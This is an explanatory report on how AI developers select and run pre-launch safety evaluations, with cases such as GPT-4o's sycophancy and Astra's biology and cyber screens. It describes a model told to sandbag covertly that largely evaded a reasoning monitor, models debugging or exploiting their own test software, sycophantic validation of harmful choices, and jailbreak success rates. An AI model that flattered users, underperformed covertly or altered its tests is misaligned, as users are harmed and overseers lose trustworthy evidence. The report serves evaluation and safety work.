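In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model pursues human approval above all else, for example by giving overly flattering answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes behaviour worse than flattery, with the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had pushed one in 100,000 of them into a harmful decision, it would have affected 5,000 people.

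OpenAI's usual process included several kinds of checks:

- automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality;
- safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model;
- a trial with a small number of users.

OpenAI red-teamed models that might be at the frontier and checked them for severe harms such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

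Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They raised concerns about its tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against these favourable results and launched the model. It later said this was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something the other checks missed.

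The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. It then used the same kind of ratings in its trials as evidence that the training had gone well, even though it had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

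OpenAI reversed this mistake within days, which it could not have done with a pathogen. That is a fair argument for testing biology first. But restoring the old model did not undo what people had already done that weekend on the withdrawn model's advice.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to show that person in a bikini, in underwear or in a sexual pose. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Many showed women who had not consented, and some showed children.

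As the pictures spread in January, the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. After more criticism, it said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X.

This harm would probably not meet OpenAI's severity criterion. It might not meet the novelty criterion either, since software for making fake nude pictures existed in 2021, although Grok made them much easier to produce and show to an audience. The harm to the people in the pictures was immediate and hard to reverse, because others could save copies before anyone deleted the originals.

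Much of the danger came from the product's design. The same image model would have done less damage in a tool that refused uploaded photographs of people or kept its results private. A tester told to misuse the feature with volunteers' photographs could probably have found the problem in an afternoon, but a team testing only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had no reason to look for it.

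### The reply that other teams handle these harms

Developers acknowledge that their short lists leave out some hazards. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts because it wants its catastrophic-risk policy to stay focused on a few central measures.

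There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because every hazard a team adds leaves it less time to test for biological weapons risks. Sycophancy tests don't require virologists, so another team can run them at the same time. A single list might also encourage managers to give a minor fault in tone and a possible bioweapon similar weight.

The arrangement works only if the other team can stop a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to decide whether to release a model. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. In September 2026, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which suggests that the promise now has some effect on launch decisions.

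### How to add a hazard to the list

Developers already revise their lists. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also provided for a search for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

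Both of Anthropic's changes refined a hazard that was already on its list. Specialists are good at this, but they are less likely to notice a hazard outside their own field. A developer should reserve some time before each launch, perhaps five person-days in every hundred, for testers who did not write the list. These testers could include customer-support staff, content moderators, doctors and people from groups that a failure would hurt. They should work without a script and use the product with the same memory, image tools and sharing features that customers will get.

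When one of these explorers finds something worrying, the next step is to describe how it could hurt someone. In the GPT-4o case, "the model feels off" might have become "a user says she has stopped taking her medication, and the model congratulates her". A tester could then have written 50 such messages and sent them to both the old and new versions. If the old model had encouraged the user 5 times and the new one 30 times, OpenAI would have had a rough but useful measurement within a day.

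Someone with the power to delay the launch must then decide how to respond to the result. That person might hold the model back, add the hazard to the tests for every launch, or give it to another team with a named owner and a deadline. Dismissing the concern is also legitimate if the reasons are recorded. Open-ended exploration will produce many false alarms, and a team that investigated all of them would have little time left to test for biological risks.

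A developer should not drop a hazard that could be catastrophic only because it fails the "measurable" criterion. Experts can make a provisional judgement, and the developer can assume an unfavourable answer until a better test exists. OpenAI's framework already takes a similar approach to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, by allowing the company to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real capabilities if it cannot overcome the problem.

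After launch, the developer should compare its list of hazards with what users report and what its monitors find. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months that includes its criteria for choosing which catastrophic threats to assess. Outsiders could then challenge an omission. A developer that adds a hazard to its list must find staff to test for it or run an existing test less often.

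## Running a quick screen and acting on the result

Once a developer has chosen which hazards to test for, it needs tests it can repeat at every launch. Automated tests provide a quick screen, and slower, in-depth tests check them. OpenAI calls the two stages "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". A quick screen relies on proxies. Testers can't watch a model help someone build a weapon, so they ask it, for example, why a laboratory experiment failed.

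OpenAI set out this procedure in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The company has since changed how it works, so the document is partly out of date, though its thresholds were still in use in November 2026.

### The procedure as OpenAI wrote it in 2025

OpenAI first decided whether its framework covered a model. The framework applied to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already dealt with the risk. That included every frontier model meant for the public and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only staff used it. It also included old models released in a new way, such as with weights anyone can download. Small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) were covered only if their abilities had risen unexpectedly. A developer can't spot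 an unexpected rise without testing, so even a model that looks exempt needs a few tests.

Testers then chose the usual low-refusal version of the model, ran it at its highest settings, and gave it the tools an attacker might add. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, they were also supposed to train the model further, since attackers could do the same. Most developers accept the principle of full elicitation, which METR lists among the common elements of company safety policies.

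The testers then ran the automated suite and compared each result with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI had set beforehand as a sign that the model might be dangerous. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that might distort them, and sent the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group could conclude that the model had or had not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for in-depth tests.

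For a model over the threshold, staff also wrote a Safeguards Report, which described how someone could cause severe harm, what would stop them and how much risk remained. The group could then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, and a committee of the board oversaw it.

The group weighed all the evidence, including how sound each test was, so no score automatically decided the outcome. A committee with this discretion can set aside a broken test, but under pressure it can also explain away an unwelcome result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done. OpenAI partly addressed this by recording the group's reasoning and letting employees request a summary.

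### What changed in August and November 2026

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced changes in practice and promised to add them to the framework later. The changes matter for quick screens because the break-in happened during testing. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship before Astra. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It also paused many Astra workloads, including some evaluations, until they met stricter security rules, so a quick screen of a model like Astra takes longer to set up than it did in 2025.

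In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI had a possibly Critical model but had not yet updated the framework. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. Whether that kept the 2025 promise depends on whether controls drawn up in weeks meet the standard the company had in mind.

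In November OpenAI said it had made a broader change by introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At each safety review between stages, OpenAI considers the model and its safeguards together. Under the 2025 procedure, a model whose scores stayed below the thresholds could go ahead with no further action. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking the model safe, and a low score is only one of them. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which seems to make the group's involvement less automatic than in 2025.

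### Why a low score says more than a high one

Anyone able to coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus could also spot a gross mistake in a published laboratory protocol. A model that can't spot such mistakes when performing at its best therefore can't yet coach a novice through that work. A model that spots all of them might still be unable to help with steps nobody has written down, or to keep a novice on track for weeks. A test can rule out a dangerous ability in this way only if any model with that ability would pass it. OpenAI makes a similar point in its May 2026 governance framework, which states that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

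This argument is compatible with OpenAI's practice of treating any one result as a lower bound only if the score is well below the threshold, because a lower bound alone can't exclude anything. If the threshold is 54%, a score of 10% probably rules the danger out, since better prompts and tools are unlikely to close such a gap, but a score of 50% doesn't.

### Astra's biology screen

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological threat, which OpenAI defines as the High level. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of human experts. For the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answers. OpenAI used another four tests to look for signs of the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert design a new threat.

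| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra | Astra, allowing for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | High | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | High | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | High | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | High | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
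| Packaging of virus shells | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

For the High tests in the last column, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For the Critical tests, it ran a separate version of the model that rarely refuses. This version scored lower than ordinary Astra on the protein test, so removing refusals does not always produce the highest score.

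The way refusals are scored makes a large difference on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well below the 80% threshold. Its adjusted score is equivalent to 54, because it counts as correct the 16 questions on which the model refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold, and it probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation, which on these figures would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the threshold, but they might disagree about a model that scored closer to it.

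OpenAI calls its adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, but it applies only to what Astra could have scored on that test with that setup. Someone with better tools might still get stronger performance from the model.

Astra crossed three of the four High thresholds. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might now be too easy to be informative, and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It treated Astra as High, as a precaution.

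OpenAI was right not to let Astra's one low score outweigh its three high ones. Astra failed the test of finding glaring errors in published protocols, which ought to be easier than finding subtle errors in unpublished ones. A model that fails an easy, necessary task should not be dangerous, so applying that rule mechanically would have cleared Astra. But Astra beat most experts on the harder-looking questions, so the low score may reflect the test or its grading more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

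None of the Critical tests crossed its threshold, though the margins varied considerably, and OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical protections for biology. In the test on virus shells, the model analyzes 5,000 examples and then ranks 1,100 new variants by how well each will package. A simple publicly available method scores 0.288, and Astra's score was about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that this ability was not improving quickly.

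SecureBio found clearer progress when the model worked on its own. A version of Astra that rarely refuses requests reached 83% of the published performance when reproducing biological AI models from papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A screen of prediction problems could miss this kind of progress. OpenAI has since added exploratory tests to its GPT-6.2 card. One of them, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. OpenAI lists some tests as informational, separately from those it uses to assess the thresholds. This is a sensible way to try out a new test, provided someone is required to respond to an alarming result.

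### When the screen led to in-depth tests

Astra's cybersecurity assessment went into the second stage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that level. It spent part of the weeks between replacing doubtful evidence with better evidence.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and attacked through a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

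OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real, well-protected software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, which an automated score would not have shown. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

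The evidence was mixed. Irregular, the outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two successes of its own. Even after the in-depth tests, the classification involved some caution.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

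Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment when a model was roughly four times more capable by a measure based on computing power, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. It now issues its main risk reports on a regular schedule instead, and publishes the test results for each new model in a system card. A periodic report can consider all of a company's models together, but it is less suited to a decision due within days, which has to rely more on the system card.

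In 2025 Google DeepMind's testers compared scores with an "alert threshold" set below the critical capability level, so that a model would trigger a warning before it became dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks that year, but after further testing the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. OpenAI's indicative thresholds instead mark the point at which a model may already have reached the capability level of concern. An earlier warning gives staff time to build safeguards, but models trigger it more often.

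In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, outside reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers, while Anthropic received the best overall grade. The grades cover what companies disclose and do in general, so they can't establish whether a particular model's screen was good enough.

### Shortcuts and when they are sound

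#### Relying on an earlier model's results

OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures for a model it has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one it judged to be below the High level, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is reasonable when the earlier model was far below the threshold and the change makes the new one smaller or cheaper. The justification is much weaker if the earlier model was close to the threshold or if the developer has added new tools. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models is based on the same reasoning but has more conditions.

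Results about a model's behaviour carry over to the next version less well than results about its ability. A developer that had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results would have released GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld.

#### A light check after an update

In a quick screen, the developer reruns a few sensitive tests and looks for surprises. The tests should match whatever has changed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also ran its biology tests on the "pro" version, which uses more computing power on each answer, because the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. The underlying model was the same, but the extra computing power could have been enough to push it over the threshold. The same check would have mattered less for a model far from any threshold.

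A light check is sound if evaluators run the same tests under the same settings on the old and new versions, and follow any surprising score with a full screen. It can't detect a hazard that the old tests didn't cover.

#### Precautionary classification

A developer can also protect a model as if it had crossed a threshold without first settling whether it has. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that they were necessary, because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would substantially help people with basic training make weapons. OpenAI did the same for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, OpenAI was planning as though new models could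 pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

This is often the best choice for a developer in a hurry. It replaces weeks of laboratory work with a decision that errs on the safe side, and a mistake mainly inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI warned, however, that Astra's protections might slow or stop defensive security work, and sometimes tasks unrelated to security.

Precaution works only if the protections exist and hold up. It is also easier to apply at a lower threshold, where a developer can switch on safeguards it already has. At the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 text called for a halt in development until it had specified safeguards, which gives the company a strong reason to find that a model is below that level. The next test of this may be biology, where thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol belong at the Critical level but is not confident that they don't.

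A developer can also stop learning how capable its models are. Fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was still treating its flagship model as High in biology on a precautionary basis. That protects the public against the High-level risk, but it doesn't show how far above the threshold the models have moved, which the developer needs to know for its next decision.

### How a quick screen goes wrong

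#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one. For this reason, OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity. Two of Astra's biology tests may also be retired.

A saturated test still flags models at the level it was built for, so it rarely causes a false negative there. But the developer cannot tell from it how fast models are approaching the next level, so developers need harder tests ready before the old ones saturate. OpenAI introduced three of its four Critical biology tests in the same card that reported Astra's scores on them.

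Those replaced two tests that had their own faults. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out that exactly one would, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. Guessing one of the five at random should then succeed about 20% of the time, two thirds of the way to the old threshold of 30%. The scores would not have shown this problem, which OpenAI found by reading transcripts of the models at work. Reading transcripts from a sample of runs is worth doing for every test.

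#### Thresholds moved after the result

A threshold protects against wishful thinking only if the developer sets it before seeing the score. OpenAI set the thresholds for its three new biology tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It was already working on replacements for the old tests before it began testing Astra, and there is no sign that it adjusted the thresholds to suit the model. But it published the thresholds and the scores on the same day, so readers have to trust that the thresholds came first.

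Developers could easily remove the doubt by giving the thresholds to an outside evaluator before the first run. When they change a test, they can report results from the old and new versions side by side once, as OpenAI did with its retired biology tests. Scoring rules need the same care. OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench between GPT-5.6 and Astra, which raised results slightly, and disclosed the change.

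#### Weak elicitation

Refusals are the easiest form of weak elicitation to correct, since testers can count them. Setup mistakes are harder to notice. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after launch because it had set the test up wrongly. That test did not measure a severe hazard, but a similar error in a biology screen could have affected the release decision.

If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its low score is no evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without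 being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. Comparing a score with those from earlier checkpoints and related tests offers some protection, since an unexplained drop is a reason to investigate.

#### A tested version that differs from the released one

Different safeguard settings can make the same underlying model look safe or unsafe. On 26 October 2026, SecureBio received variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with several different settings. In one, OpenAI had switched off the separate biology filters so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse. Unlike earlier models, this variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators delivered preliminary findings on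 30 October, OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the updated version of this variant refused every request on the same test. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably still have had some protection. But OpenAI would have been relying on one layer of protection when it thought it had two. The fix worked because SecureBio could test again. If OpenAI had made a late change for some other reason and skipped the retest, the October results would have applied to a version nobody was going to use.

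#### Letting the model build or repair its own tests

Developers now use AI agents to write test problems, grade answers and debug the software that runs the tests. This saves time and can improve a test. The public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, could not always identify which flaw a model had exploited. OpenAI added another agent that examines each attempt and checks whether repairing the intended flaw would stop the attack. OpenAI then reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

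The risk is greater when the agent is the model under test. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug its own evaluation software, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its tests this way. A model could also distort its results by mistake. If it misunderstands a virology question, it may "correct" the answer key to match its error, which would raise its score. A developer can use an older or unrelated model for debugging, keep answer keys where the tested model can't reach them, and have a person check every change to the scoring. Those checks take skilled staff time, which is often what the developer was trying to save.

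## How many tests and how many hours are enough

Skilled staff may be the scarcest resource in a rapid assessment, but running too few automated tests can also leave the results inconclusive. A short run of tests rules out only fairly common failures, and the lowest failure rate it can rule out is simple to calculate.

### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it. It gets through one use without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, so the limit is where

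(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The 1% is a ceiling, so the true rate could be far lower or even zero. If one of the 300 trials fails, the ceiling rises to about 1.6%.

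If a failure has probability p per use, the same reasoning gives a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching it in n tests. The last column below shows this chance for a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

| Clean trials | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures a day at the ceiling, with a million uses | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9.5% |
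| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | Almost 100% |

If a model fails in a particular way once in every 10,000 uses, 1,000 trials have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. At a million uses a day, which is low for a popular chatbot, it would happen about 100 times a day.

The conversion to daily failures works only if the trials resemble actual use. A tester who asks 300 questions about weapons learns the approximate failure rate on such questions, which make up a tiny share of ordinary traffic. If ten people a day ask for serious help with a weapon and the model fails 1% of the time, it will help one of them every ten days on average, which may still be far too often if the weapon is biological.

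### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Trials are often less independent than they look. A team might write ten scenarios and reword each one 30 times to get 300 prompts. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the team has effectively run only ten trials, and the ceiling on the rate of harmful answers is about 26%. Grading errors also raise the ceiling. If an automated grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the ceiling for 300 trials with none detected doubles from 1% to 2%.

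A model can also answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to trick them. With randomness switched off and one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With randomness on and 10,000 answers sampled per question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The single-answer test also missed a difference between models, since Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling.

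Wording can matter even more. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every question. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from roughly one in eight million to 28%. A tester who asked the original question a million times would probably have seen no harmful answer.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Testers can sample prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, but these may miss the new uses customers find for a more capable model. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

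The assumptions don't hold for determined attackers, who don't draw prompts at random from ordinary traffic and who learn from each refusal. Even an attacker who learned nothing could succeed by persisting, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. The attacker can then share what worked, and a failure that was one in 10,000 in testing may become routine for everyone who has the prompt.

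Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 leading commercial models with single prompts and with attacks that adapted over several turns. The success rate was higher for the adaptive attacks against GPT-5.4 (nearly 25%, up from the low single digits), Gemini 3 Pro (73%, up from about 18%) and Claude models (between 11% and 16%, up from the low single digits). Amazon's three Nova models did better against the adaptive attacks than against single prompts, so a developer can't apply a standard correction to its single-prompt score.

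### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer can't run three million trials for every hazard and have experts check the answers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures that probably won't appear in a small sample.

A model that refuses a question today might still give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each question's "elicitation probability", its chance of producing the bad behaviour, and examines how the highest probabilities rise as the sample of questions grows.

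In their data, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probabilities (the chances that a question draws a harmful answer) tends to shrink towards zero by a constant proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it. As an invented example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. At that rate, the worst question in 10,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Testers would almost never see a harmful answer, but users could well see one after launch.

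Tests of the method mainly used questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 questions, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a developer can still use such a forecast to distinguish a problem likely to occur once a year from one likely to occur every day. Across all sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the worst result 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

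Using more test questions did not always make forecasts much more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often especially risky questions would turn up, going from 100 test questions to 1,000 reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 7 to about 6.

For their main results, they assume that questions after launch come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers do not adapt. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

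Most of the study also used a shortcut, calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling many answers to each question. A model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, so this could miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues remove that limitation by making a less safe copy of the model. They adjust its internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the copy. If the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a failure.

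Making the copy requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. Evaluators limited to a commercial version may not even manage ordinary sampling, because limits on the number of queries can prevent statistically significant results, as Charnock and colleagues point out. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered copy. It samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end badly.

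An estimate of zero from these methods needs as much caution as a test run with no failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that some methods return exactly zero because they never find an input that triggers the event. Other methods tend to overestimate the probability, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer those. Their study used very small models, and Angell and colleagues used models that answer without first reasoning at length, so developers should check these methods on frontier models before relying on them for a launch.

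### How hurried elicitation produces false negatives

More trials don't help if the tester has set the model up badly. A model without the right tools will keep failing for the same reason.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and that a quick screen correctly clears 70% of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 would be safe, and the screen would clear 560 of the safe ones.

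With careful elicitation, the screen might catch 90% of the dangerous models and clear 580 models, 20 of them (about 3%) dangerous. With hurried elicitation, it might catch only 60% and clear 640 models, 80 of them (12.5%) dangerous. The hurried screen also triggers fewer in-depth tests, 360 instead of 420, so a manager could mistake it for the more efficient one.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the screen.

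| Dangerous models caught | Share of cleared models that are dangerous, if 20% are dangerous to begin with | The same, if 50% are dangerous to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 12.5% | 36.4% |

A careful screen of a model that is probably near the threshold therefore leaves as much doubt as a hurried screen of one that probably isn't. A developer that expects a large jump in ability should budget more time for elicitation, even if its last model passed easily.

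Nobody knows what share of dangerous models these screens catch, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. But testers can measure how much a score rises when they work harder on elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks of experiments with an agent's tools, instructions and design raised a leading model's success rate on cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points, without any change to the model itself. AISI's best setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) that its unoptimised setup needed. A developer that allowed one week for this work could have reported a score several points too low, which would matter if the threshold fell between the reported score and the achievable one.

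Extra attempts raise scores too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that in AISI's testing on expert-level cyber tasks, the model solved 66.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If every attempt at every task had had an independent two-in-three chance of success, five attempts would have solved more than 99%. The actual figure of 90.5% suggests that some tasks were beyond the model however often it tried, while success on others depended on luck. The single-attempt score had a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so AISI could not have used it to tell whether the model was above or below a threshold of, say, 75%.

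Testers often get only a few attempts at longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of AISI's ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, a tester with time for only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) later put the success rate for the same model and network at three in ten. The difference could be due to chance, or AISI may have used a different version or setup.

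Testers must also decide how long each attempt may last. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each narrow task and 100 million for each simulated network, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. AISI had limited each task to 2.5 million tokens for its estimates of long-term progress. A fixed limit is useful for comparing models over the years, but an attacker can pay for more tokens.

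AISI's latest network test, Zero Energy, shows how a tight time limit could hide what a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated company in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each attempt after a day, most would probably have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, money need not prevent a developer from repeating a test like this 30 times, and AISI could run many such attempts in parallel. Finding enough time is harder, because testers often have to read one set of attempts before they know what to improve for the next.

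### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

The time a skilled person needs to find a way around safeguards is a more useful measure of them than the failure rate. By the time of the trends report, AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

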